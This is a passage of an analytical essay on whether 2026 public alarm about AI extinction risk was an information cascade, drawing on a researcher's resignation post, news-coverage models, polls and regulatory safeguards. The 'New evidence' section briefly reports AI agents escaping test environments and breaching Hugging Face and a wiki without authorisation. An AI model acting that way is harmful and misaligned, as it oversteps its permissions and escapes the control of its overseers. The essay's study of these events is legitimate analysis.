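Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, promised legislation to pause AI development. According to Lichtenberg, Sanders had already been working on that legislation, so Cruz's remark is better evidence that the post changed what politicians were willing to say. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

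On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on companies to jointly slow the development of the most powerful models. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation, and he committed Anthropic to the first step. Kleine Zeitung reports that the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind supported him in writing, as did Elon Musk. At the end of the month, the White House and six technology companies reached a voluntary accord.

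The essay was a notable change for a company that had dropped its promise to pause only seven months earlier. But a slowdown that applied to everyone would not put Anthropic behind its rivals, so it would hurt the company less than keeping that promise would have. Coxon's post probably affected the essay's timing. It may have had less effect on the content, since Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* mentions that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

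### How much of it was organised

Critics on the political right accused Coxon of being a plant. The Washington Post found "little evidence" for this, as quoted in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* (Althouse, 2026). Coxon had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

However, the launch was partly planned. Coxon revised the thread several times with a friend and asked about ten people to share it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, shared it with his 50,000 followers within ten minutes. The Daily Wire points out that the Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive on the resignation that evening, so Coxon had probably spoken to a reporter beforehand. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) repeats a report by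 the website Pirate Wires that on 9 September a communications firm, whose clients include Eliezer Yudkowsky, tried to book an interview for Coxon. Coxon told Fox News that day that he had not worked with any third parties. RedState is a partisan source, and an email from the day after the post does not show that the firm planned the launch.

If the accounts are right, Coxon acted as an availability entrepreneur, though he may also have believed everything he said. Organised campaigns had already been promoting such warnings for years. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Promotion alone therefore cannot explain why this warning spread so much further.

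### Luck

Lichtenberg applies Kuran and Sunstein's theory to the episode and suggests that something as trivial as when the post went up or who shared it first could have set off a cascade. Such small accidents can also decide the outcome in Granovetter's threshold model.

One post might need only a little luck to get far more views than another. Suppose that a post starts with 50,000 views, about one for each of Kokotajlo's followers, and that each view leads through sharing to an average of r further views. If r is below 1, the total is 50,000 ÷ (1 − r). With r = 0.992, the post gets about 6 million views, roughly as many as Leike's. With r = 0.9997, it gets about 167 million, roughly as many as Coxon's. The second post gets about 27 times as many views as the first, although people pass it on less than 1 percent more readily.

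Real sharing is more complicated, because X's software promotes popular posts and television coverage leads more people to them. But the calculation shows why a huge difference in views does not imply a huge difference in public opinion. Luck, sharper wording or a more receptive audience could each have made the small difference needed, and there are too few comparable warnings to rule out luck.

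### Opposition to data centres

Lichtenberg also thinks the public had become readier to hear bad news about AI because of a backlash against the data centres it runs on. Polls in February and March 2026 found majority opposition for the first time. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent did not think building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about higher electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both earlier welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new data centres.

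People who object to data centres because of their electricity bills need not believe that AI will kill them, but they may be more willing to believe and share an accusation from inside an industry they already dislike. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that everyday worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance can lead people towards concern about losing control of AI. Sharma's case is hard to fit with this explanation, because he resigned just as opinion on data centres was turning, yet his post did not do much better than Leike's had two years before. Either the backlash took some months to have an effect, or it had an effect only in combination with something else.

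Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on Chapman University's annual survey, says that AI entered Americans' top ten fears for the first time in April 2026. The two fears that made the list were that AI would harm politics and that it would harm the economy. Chapman had not asked these specific questions about AI before, so the ranking can't show whether these fears rose suddenly.

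### New evidence

The last explanation is that people were responding to new information. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken out of test environments or entered outside systems without authorisation. In July, OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The weekend before Coxon resigned, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*, Reuters revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year.

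AI systems had also become much more capable. METR, a non-profit that tests them, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Its estimates rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to many hours for the best models of 2026, although METR considers the longest estimates unreliable.

Coxon's post contributed little to this evidence. Forlini complained that it included no documents or specific examples, and Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried about what the race would lead to. On CNN he called incidents like the one at Hugging Face "warning shots".

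The breaches are evidence for one step in the argument that AI could cause extinction, because they show that agents can act outside their instructions and get into systems they were not supposed to reach. They don't show that an agent would want to kill everyone or could do so. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 5 percent, and thought such breaches twice as likely if AI was going to cause extinction than if it was not, should raise her estimate to about 9.5 percent after hearing of them. Someone who thought breaches almost equally likely in either case would hardly change her estimate.

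New evidence probably explains more of the alarm among insiders than among the public. The July letter followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment, and its signers were well placed to understand what had happened. The public reacted most strongly in September, after a post that added almost nothing to the evidence. If the evidence alone had alarmed the public, we would expect the largest reaction in July or August.

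### The cascade criteria in 2023 and 2026

Most of the public had little private information about extinction in either year. But in 2023 they relied mainly on the names of the signatories, while in 2026 they could also point to an actual break-in.

In 2026, people were more clearly responding to one another. Hubinger and Marks replied directly to Coxon, and Sanders cited him in a letter inviting senators to a briefing. This is good evidence that Coxon influenced what they said and when, but not that he changed what they believed.

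Researchers seemed to be more open about their views. Hinton had waited until he left Google to speak freely, and the OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn while still at the company did so anonymously. In 2026 Hubinger and Steele gave their views openly while still employed. Coxon said executives were still more frightened in private than in public, but speaking up had evidently become safer for at least some of their staff.

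As in 2023, dissent did not become rarer. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the reaction as a "doom loop", though his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic. The AI researcher Gary Marcus knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Some of the hostility followed party lines, which was new. If that continues, separate local cascades could develop on the left and right, with people judging the warning by who repeats it.

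Polls gave no clear sign that the concern was fragile. On 30 September, days after the story about the communications firm, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though some interviews may have preceded the story. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reported that 59 percent of 1,800 Russians polled online in early November thought fears of AI escaping human control were justified. Concern did not necessarily decide votes. Dossier's *The Midterms and AI’s Credibility Problem*, a pro-AI opinion piece, says AI was not the focal point of the American elections that month.

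The public reaction in September 2026 therefore looks more like a cascade than the 2023 reaction did. Researchers, as in 2023, seem mainly to have been disclosing concerns they already had.

### Separating evidence from imitation

New evidence can strengthen a cascade by making people more likely to pass on a warning, and sharing then multiplies the effect. Suppose that the summer's breaches raised r in the earlier calculation from 0.992 to 0.9997. The extra 160 million views would have required both the breaches and the sharing, so it would make no sense to assign a percentage of them to each cause.

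An experiment could measure how the breaches and Coxon's warning combine to affect public alarm. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about the breaches, the warning, both or neither, then ask them whether they considered extinction a serious risk. Suppose 20 percent said yes after reading neither, 26 percent after the breaches alone and 24 percent after the warning alone. If the effects added up, 30 percent would say yes after reading both. A result of 38 percent would mean that each made the other more persuasive. Researchers could also tell half of the people who read the warning that it had 170 million views, to test whether its popularity made it more persuasive. Most Americans may now have heard of both, so the study would need to be ready for the next episode.

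To explain what happened in September, we would need surveys of the same people in June, late August and mid-September. A rise in alarm by August would point to the breaches, and a later rise among people who had seen the post would point to Coxon. Comparing places where companies planned data centres with similar places where they did not would help test the effect of the backlash. X could also disclose how many separate accounts the post reached, and how many of those it reached because someone they followed had shared it.

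## What counts of coverage, searches and polls show

If people copied one another's alarm about AI, that should have affected the timing of articles, posts and searches. In a cascade, each item makes others more likely, so items cluster and attention persists after the event that started it. When people react separately to the same news, attention should jump at once and soon fade. Real data rarely fit either description exactly, but mathematical models can help distinguish the two.

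### How one article leads to others

In a self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process, each event temporarily makes further events more likely, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) divides events into "immigrants", which arrive from outside, and "offspring", which earlier events trigger. For example, a news report that a scientist has resigned is an immigrant, and a column replying to it is its offspring.

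The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further events that each event triggers directly, like r in the earlier calculation for Jacob Coxon's resignation post. One immigrant leads on average to n offspring, then to n² in the next generation, and so on. If n is below 1, the expected total, counting the immigrant, is:

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

With n = 0.5, one outside event leads to two items in total, on average. The average rises to five at n = 0.8 and ten at n = 0.9. When n is 1 or above, the expected total is infinite, so growth stops only when conditions change, for instance when the audience loses interest.

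These are averages, and individual clusters vary widely. If the number of items each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, a common assumption, about 45 percent of outside events trigger nothing when n = 0.8. Chance alone can therefore give two equally striking warnings very different amounts of coverage.

When outside events arrive at a constant rate, n is also the share of all events that earlier events triggered, according to *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013). With n = 0.8, earlier articles would have prompted 80 of every 100 articles. But news about AI does not arrive at a constant rate. If an analyst attributed 80 articles to earlier coverage when new products had directly prompted 40 of them, the true ratio would be 0.4.

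A high ratio can occur without panic. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) estimates n at about 0.8 for market data from the Chicago exchange operator CME, where one message tends to trigger another within a fraction of a millisecond.

### Bursts from outside and bursts that build from within

Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, inferred the causes of attention from how it rises and falls. Their introductory example compares two internet searches. Searches for "tsunami" jumped after the Asian tsunami of December 2004 and then declined slowly. Searches for a Harry Potter film grew for some time before its release and fell at a similar pace afterwards, as one would expect if interest spread by word of mouth.

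They then modelled the views of YouTube videos as a self-exciting process:

λ(t) = V(t) + Σ μᵢ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the rate of views at time t, and V(t) is the part of that rate caused by outside events, such as a mention on television. Viewer i, who watched at an earlier time tᵢ, influences μᵢ other people, and φ describes how long those people take to watch. Most watch soon, but some wait for weeks, so φ falls in proportion to 1/t^(1+θ), where θ is between 0 and 1. When people share a video widely, new viewers keep replacing those who have lost interest, so attention fades more slowly than if everyone were reacting to the original event.

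With θ = 0.4, the value that best fitted the videos, the model predicts three kinds of burst:

| Cause of the burst | Growth before the peak | Decline after the peak | Daily views on day 10, compared with day 1 | Share of all views on the peak day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside event, little sharing | Very little | 1/t^1.4 | 4% | 80% or more |
| Outside event, much sharing | Very little | 1/t^0.6 | 25% | 20 to 80% |
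| Word of mouth | Considerable | 1/t^0.2 | 63% | 20% or less |

Crane and Sornette tested this on nearly five million videos over eight months. About 90 percent had little activity or views that looked random. They sorted the other 500,000 or so into three groups by the share of views on the peak day, and the most common rate of decline in each group was close to the predicted one. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a video that people soon forget will naturally have most of its views on one day. Growth before the peak is a better test, since the rate of decline afterwards does not determine it. Videos that declined slowly had indeed grown much more before the peak.

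In the second kind of burst, an outside event starts a cascade, so an analyst who traces a wave of coverage to an open letter or a resignation has not ruled out a cascade. *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences* warns that outside and inside causes are usually "intimately entangled", and *Expecting to be HIP* (2016) argues that most popular items online keep getting new pushes from outside while people share them.

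Daily counts can also hide how attention spreads. Coxon's post had received about two-thirds of its views by the end of the day after he published it. In daily counts, that would look like an outside event followed by moderate sharing, but the post could hardly have reached so many people so quickly without heavy sharing or promotion by X's software. An analyst would need hourly or even minute-by-minute counts to see its audience grow.

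### How much of the news was about extinction

Total coverage of AI is a poor guide to coverage of extinction risk. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, describe a study by Gilardi and colleagues that examined the volume and tone of AI news and proposed four narratives: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balance of risks, and effective accelerationism, the view that people should develop technology as fast as possible. A count of articles that mention "AI risk" would mix at least three of these.

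Worry about losing control of AI was in the news long before ChatGPT. Anthis and colleagues also cite Fast and Horvitz, who found that this worry grew over 30 years of New York Times articles, as did hope for benefits such as better healthcare.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that words to do with danger became more common in the articles it analysed after ChatGPT's release, as did references to "AI risks" that did not explain what the risks were. Such vague warnings let each reader imagine a different danger, so they could have increased alarm about extinction without mentioning it. In Sweden, however, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that articles about short-term risks increased most, while articles about long-term risks increased less. Most articles did not argue mainly about risk.

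Two studies by the same team compared countries. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify and classify the harms described in each article, which could fall into several categories.

| Category of harm | Lowest share of articles | United States | Highest share of articles |
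|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Israel, 25.1% | 37.3% | South Africa, 44.6% |
| Malicious use | United States, 31.1% | 31.1% | Australia, 38.6% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | India, 15.5% | 20.2% | Israel, 25.9% |

Extinction belongs to a fourth category, the safety and failures of AI systems, which appeared in 20 percent of the American articles and 21.4 percent of the Israeli ones, the two highest shares. The category also covers ordinary faults, such as a chatbot with weak safeguards, so the share of articles about extinction must have been smaller. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), the same team's study of 27 countries, gave existential risks their own category, which ranked fifth of six, ahead of only environmental risks.

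American news outlets emphasized different dangers of AI depending on their politics. In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues found that right-wing outlets covered malicious use most, often accusing governments or companies of using AI against conservatives. When discussing the safety of AI systems, these outlets tended to write about mass harm or extinction, while left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable products. This difference could help local cascades form, because people on each side would more easily recall different examples. However, the team illustrated the difference in safety coverage with quotations and did not count how often each side mentioned extinction.

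The focus on nearer dangers extended even to people known for worrying about extinction. Researchers sorted 884 posts about AI risk from the online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, covering the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. The proportion mainly about tangible dangers, such as criminals misusing chatbots, rose from 28.5 to 39.5 percent, while the proportion about abstract ones, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence, fell. The researchers thought this count probably exaggerated the change, because many posts discussed both. The number of posts about superintelligence may also have grown even though their share fell.

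### A test for extinction coverage

The Korean, Dutch and cross-national studies of AI news counted, classified or compared texts. None fitted a self-exciting model, so they don't show how much of the coverage of extinction was prompted by other coverage.

Researchers could estimate this with existing data. Allaham and colleagues found their articles through GDELT, a database that monitors online news around the world. Researchers could run a similar search up to late 2026 for articles about extinction by AI and remove duplicate copies of agency reports, which would otherwise look like imitation. They would then list the outside events in advance, including the release of GPT-4, the extinction statement of May 2023, the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation. They could compare a model in which only those events prompt articles with one in which articles also prompt each other. If the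 second model better predicted coverage in months not used to fit it, that would be evidence of self-excitation.

Researchers could also run the same analysis on a less alarming subject, such as AI and copyright. Journalists follow up one another's stories on every subject, so the result to look for would be a higher branching ratio for extinction than for copyright. The decline after each event would provide another check. Coverage that journalists had not passed on should nearly vanish within ten days of the peak, although the exact rates from YouTube might not apply to newspapers.

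Even a clear result would not show that anyone had changed their mind. A newspaper may follow a rival's story because it sells, and a count of coverage gives an article that ridicules the fear of extinction the same weight as one that spreads it. *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) cites a study by Schwarz of 501 popular YouTube videos about AI, in which people were more likely to watch and comment on videos that emphasised threats to society. Editors who noticed this would have a reason to publish frightening stories even if they were not frightened themselves.

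### Korean news and its readers

Kim and Jung looked for social amplification between the press and its readers in South Korea. From the news portal Naver, they collected 56,468 articles published between January 2023 and June 2024 that mentioned generative AI, which produces text or images. They also collected up to ten of the most-liked comments on each article, 68,393 in total. They then used software to group the articles' sentences and the longer comments by topic.

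Coverage rose steadily, with spikes around major events. The largest news topics were about business, including how companies were adopting AI, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, and the stock market. Readers commented most on short selling, smartphones and Korean internet companies, but also on game regulation and cryptocurrency losses. One comment in the cryptocurrency topic compared ChatGPT to *The Terminator*.

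To find out which dangers each group stressed, Kim and Jung measured how closely the language of each topic resembled the definitions of 22 risks. A score of 1 would mean an exact match, and they treated 0.5 as the lowest meaningful score.

| Rank | News articles | Readers' comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity, 0.576 | Misuse, 0.507 |
| 2 | Misuse, 0.558 | Industry disruption, 0.506 |
| 3 | Industry disruption, 0.518 | Governance, 0.492 |
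| 4 | Governance, 0.510 | Labour market, 0.483 |
| 5 | Hallucination (false output), 0.508 | Leakage of sensitive information, 0.482 |

Kim and Jung conclude that the news media amplified some risks, but that the effect was largely limited to particular stations and often did not reach the comments. The difference in subject matter supports this conclusion, but the scores support it only weakly. Three risks appear in both lists, and misuse, which they say the public amplified, scored higher in the news than in the comments. The method also measures what a text is about rather than how alarming it is, so a reassuring article about cybersecurity could score as high as a terrifying one. Kim and Jung acknowledge that they had no fully objective measure of amplification.

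Extinction was not among the 22 risks, so the study could not have detected a cascade about it. The most-liked comments on a news site also come from an unusual group of people responding to subjects editors chose. Still, if journalists had spread general alarm about AI to these readers, we might expect more of them to write about it and fewer about short selling.

### The Dutch panel

A better way to study the influence of the news is to question the same people repeatedly and find out what they read. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, did this in the Netherlands. They analysed 2,056 articles about ChatGPT published from January to October 2023 and surveyed a panel four times over the same months. After removing unreliable answers, they had 1,212 people in the first survey and 750 in the last. These months were a good time to look for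 a panic because they included the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement.

Awareness of ChatGPT grew quickly. In January and February, 56 percent of the panel had heard of it. Of those who had not, 38 percent had learned of it by the next survey. In the two surveys after that, 39 percent and then 28 percent of the remaining people had learned of it. These figures imply that about 88 percent had heard of it by the autumn. The true figure may be slightly lower, because Dubèl and colleagues excluded people who said they had heard of ChatGPT and later said they had not.

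News coverage contributed to awareness of ChatGPT. Dubèl and colleagues estimated each person's exposure from the outlets they read and the number of articles in each outlet over the previous four weeks. Their model predicts that an otherwise average person with fairly low exposure had a 45 percent chance of learning about ChatGPT between surveys, compared with 54 percent for someone with fairly high exposure.

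But neither the news nor the public became more alarmed. The number of articles rose and then fell. Their overall tone did not change significantly, although the proportion of negative sentences about ChatGPT decreased. Panel members came to expect a slightly smaller and slightly better effect on society. People who read more negative coverage did not become significantly more negative.

The measure of exposure was rough because nobody knows which articles each person read, and rough measures make real effects harder to find. But it did detect an effect on awareness, so it would probably have detected a large effect on opinion too. The survey also asked only whether ChatGPT would make society better or worse, so it could have missed people who thought the chatbot useful but were becoming more afraid of its successors.

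Although alarm was not growing, *Has the AI Revolution Started Yet* (2024), a survey of 1,489 Dutch adults, found that people on average expected ChatGPT's impact to be large and negative. Few had used it at the time, and those who had were more positive. If using it made them more positive, wider use could have reduced the public's fear while warnings about AI continued.

### Searches and repeated polls

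Few people looked up extinction by AI after the warnings of 2023. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" also stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news reports of suicides linked to chatbots. The rise looks like the effect of a vivid outside event. But search indexes usually show a term relative to the busiest moment in the comparison, so "near zero" can still mean many thousands of searches. People worried about extinction may also have typed something else, such as "will AI kill us".

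Polls are harder to compare because small differences in wording can change the answers a lot. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question for several years: whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Pew survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
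| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Almost all of the increase happened in about eight months. During that time millions of people first used ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the pause letter and extinction statement appeared, so we cannot tell from the series which of them mattered most. Concern then stayed level for two years while governments turned away from extinction risk. This fits poorly with the theory that the public had become bored with the subject, but the question is about AI in general, and many people may have had jobs or privacy in mind.

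Three polls about the survival of humanity show why wording matters:

| Date and pollster | Question | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, Reuters/Ipsos | Agree that AI could threaten humanity's future | 61% |
| October 2025, YouGov | Think AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| September 2026, Quinnipiac | Are concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

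Differences between the questions could account for both the apparent fall in fear in these figures and the apparent surge after Coxon's resignation. Someone who saw a 10 percent chance of extinction could be very concerned about it and still not consider it likely.

Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60 percent. They base this on various polls, including a 2023 British government survey and their own organisation's June 2025 survey of five countries, so their finding is weaker evidence of stability than Pew's series. In the 2025 survey, people who could name any problem put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

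People can therefore tell a pollster that they are worried about AI without giving it much thought. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, existential risk came last of six themes. Public concern about extinction seems widespread but shallow, which would explain why poll figures are high even though searches are few.

### Whether coverage led opinion

Dutch people who read more about ChatGPT heard of it sooner. Dubèl and colleagues measured the coverage before each survey, so the coverage clearly came before the awareness.

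Coverage of AI and opinion about its dangers mostly did not move together. The tone of what Dutch people read had no detectable effect on their views, and Korean readers often discussed different subjects from the articles they were commenting on. Most Americans already agreed in May 2023 that AI could threaten humanity, although extinction was a minor theme in the news. Films and their own experience of the technology may have influenced them more. Or a few very prominent stories may have mattered more than the thousands of routine ones that dominate counts of coverage.

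Early 2023 may have been an exception in the United States, where concern and coverage of AI's dangers both increased. Pew's surveys were too far apart to show which rose first, and both could have been responses to ChatGPT. The same uncertainty applies to September 2026. Quinnipiac published its poll three weeks after Coxon's post, but without an answer to the same question from August, its 73 percent figure is little evidence of the post's effect.

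## Rules meant to withstand waves of alarm

During a wave of alarm, legislators rarely know how much of it comes from evidence and how much from imitation. Kuran and Sunstein therefore proposed that governments set up safeguards in advance. These safeguards, which they compared to circuit breakers, would slow a demand for action long enough for someone to check the facts, while leaving voters free to decide which risks they most want to reduce. They were not arguing for less regulation. They cited an estimate that the US government could save 60,000 more lives a year for the same money, or the same number as before for up to $31 billion less.

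### The proposals of 1999

Members of Congress respond quickly to frightened voters, and each committee handles only its own subject. Kuran and Sunstein wanted a committee on risk, with authority over laws and budgets, to rank hazards and publicise cases where money was going to the wrong hazards. Lobbyists would try to influence the committee, but a published ranking would make it easier to see how much their demands would cost.

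Cost-benefit analysis would make officials consider the drawbacks of a measure as well as the danger it addresses. Regulators once considered requiring young children to fly in their own safety seats. Analysts found that the rule would increase deaths because more families would drive instead of flying, and their finding helped defeat the proposal. Cost-benefit analysis also supported removing lead from petrol.

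Under peer review, outside scientists would check the evidence behind a regulation. They might be as reluctant as anyone to contradict a popular fear, so Kuran and Sunstein suggested keeping the reviewers' names secret. They admitted that scientists have biases too, and that experts can be more overconfident than laypeople when events are very hard to predict.

They also wanted stronger powers for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which oversees federal regulation. Its staff would set priorities across government, try to replicate doubtful studies and compare American policy with that of other countries to look for mistakes. Courts would be able to strike down rules whose costs were grossly out of proportion to their benefits.

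Kuran and Sunstein proposed a public website that would give the probability of each hazard in terms a high-school student could understand, with more detail for those who wanted it and both sides of any scientific dispute. It would also publish anonymous polls beside deliberately non-anonymous ones, to reveal opinions people were hiding. They preferred a private operator because it would be harder to keep a government site nonpartisan.

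Kuran and Sunstein's most contentious suggestion was to let producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about a product. Twelve states already had such laws, mainly for perishable food. Kuran and Sunstein thought the laws were at least as likely to do good as harm, but accepted that they might silence people who knew of a real danger. Such a law would probably not have helped the apple growers in the Alar case. The campaigners' potency figure came from the EPA, so the growers would have struggled to prove a deliberate lie.

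| Safeguard | Against an unfounded alarm | Against neglect of a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Risk committee | Compares the feared hazard with others | Can take up a hazard that has no lobby |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Shows the drawbacks of acting | Shows the losses from not acting, if anyone can estimate them |
| Peer review | Finds errors in frightening studies | Finds errors in reassuring ones, if officials submit them |
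| Central review | Keeps small risks from absorbing large budgets | Makes officials responsible for seeing that major risks get attention |
| Information site | Lets people check a rumour | Can reveal worries that people do not voice |
| Courts | Strike down unjustified rules | Little help, since there is usually no rule to review |
| Disparagement laws | Deter deliberate falsehoods | No help, and they may deter warnings |

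Kuran and Sunstein think that peer review and cost-benefit analysis would have exposed the weakness of the Alar estimate, though perhaps too late to save the product. The slowness of review is a general problem, which also arose with the leaked chromosome study at Love Canal. A review that takes months cannot stop a panic that spreads in days, but it can still influence the size of a later programme such as Superfund.

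### Values, and the biases of officials

Sunstein later argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) for giving more authority to experts whom politicians could not easily pressure. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) replied in *Fear of Democracy* that he had overlooked cultural cognition, people's tendency to form views of risk that fit their idea of a good society. Someone may fear nuclear power partly because she dislikes a society run by large organisations and specialists. An expert who corrects her fear as a factual error also removes her political opinion from the decision. Kahan and colleagues argue that cultural cognition helps explain disagreements among experts too, so insulating experts from politics would not make them neutral.

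Kuran and Sunstein had already accepted part of this objection in 1999, when they wrote that democratic policy may have to depart from expert rankings. For AI, the objection is weak when the question is whether extinction is possible, but stronger when it is how much progress to give up for safety. Kahan and colleagues themselves suggest a defence of Sunstein's approach, which is that leaving such decisions to experts might spare a country a bitter fight over whose values the law endorses. That might be useful now that some reactions to warnings about AI follow party lines.

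Officials may also be no more rational than the people they protect. *Behavioral Public Choice* (Viscusi and Gayer 2015) cites a review of articles that used findings about human irrationality to recommend paternalistic policies. Of those articles, 95.5 percent contained no analysis of policymakers' own cognitive abilities. Voters also press officials to act on voters' biases, and a bad rule usually hurts the official who makes it less than the citizens who live under it. Viscusi and Gayer quote Sunstein as conceding that individual biases have counterparts in public life.

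This objection is strong against relying on wise officials, but weaker against procedures that make officials publish their reasons and submit them to critics. Viscusi and Gayer urge caution about government intervention because people have good reason to correct mistakes that harm them. That argument doesn't apply to extinction, since nobody can escape it by declining to buy an AI product.

### Cost-benefit analysis without a frequency

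Suppose that a safety rule would cost $10 billion and that officials value each life at $10 million. The deaths of 340 million Americans would then count as a loss of $3,400 trillion, even without including people abroad or future generations. The rule would be worth its cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by 3 in a million. Nobody can measure so small a change, so the result depends on how seriously an official already takes the danger. Almost any rule will pass if the official takes it seriously, and every rule will fail if the official dismisses it and enters a zero.

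The analysis still has uses. Officials can estimate what a rule would cost and, if two rules seem equally protective, choose the cheaper one. They can also ask what a rule might prevent AI from doing, such as helping to develop medicines. But they still have to judge the probability of extinction, even if they present that judgement as a calculation.

In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein discussed the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Following it in daily life would be paralysing, because almost anything we do could end in disaster. Sunstein defended it for a narrow class of cases, in which the worst outcome is catastrophic, people cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, and avoiding the worst outcome would not itself impose extremely high costs.

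A requirement to report dangerous incidents would easily meet the condition about costs. A worldwide halt to AI development might not, since it could mean losing important medical advances. People will also disagree about whether the probabilities are unknown. AI researchers estimated them in Katja Grace's surveys, but these estimates may reflect little more than unease.

### How much evidence to require

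The *International AI Safety Report* is AI's nearest equivalent to the public information site. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and an advisory panel includes nominees from about 30 countries and several international organisations. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The report summarises the research and describes disagreements but does not recommend policies. This can help against both panic and neglect, because a government that exaggerates or ignores a danger must explain why it departs from a summary that its own nominee helped to review.

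The International AI Safety Report has limits as a check on public alarm. A yearly assessment cannot keep up with alarm that spreads in a day, although the team has published shorter updates between editions. Bengio signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, so some sceptics may distrust a project he leads. Nobody has added the paired polls that Kuran and Sunstein wanted.

The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, but those that wait for strong evidence may leave people exposed. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues in the journal *Science*, argued that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should also help produce evidence. It favoured more testing before release, more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside researchers.

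Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments will neglect some risks if they demand too much proof. They compared such demands to the tobacco industry's long campaign to present the harm from smoking as unsettled. They also argued that the available evidence is skewed, because companies control much of it and familiar, measurable harms are easier to study than unprecedented ones. To remedy this, they proposed starting with regulation that requires companies to disclose what they know.

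The two groups therefore recommend many of the same rules, and differ mainly in what they fear calls for "evidence" could lead to. Casper and his co-authors have the stronger case on extinction, because a government that waited for proof would act too late. But if missing evidence never counted against a claimed danger, no warning could ever be refuted. A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance which findings would lead to which restrictions.

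Capability thresholds are meant to withstand waves of alarm. Before training a model, a developer might decide not to release it without certain safeguards if tests show it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Kuran and Sunstein recommended precommitment of this general kind, in which people bind themselves while they are calm. A threshold that depends on test results should work equally well during a panic and a lull. It fails if the tests miss the ability, or if the company changes the threshold when it becomes inconvenient, much as Anthropic in February 2026 dropped its promise to pause.

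### Illinois' SB 315

Illinois enacted some of these safeguards on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) calls it the first American law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

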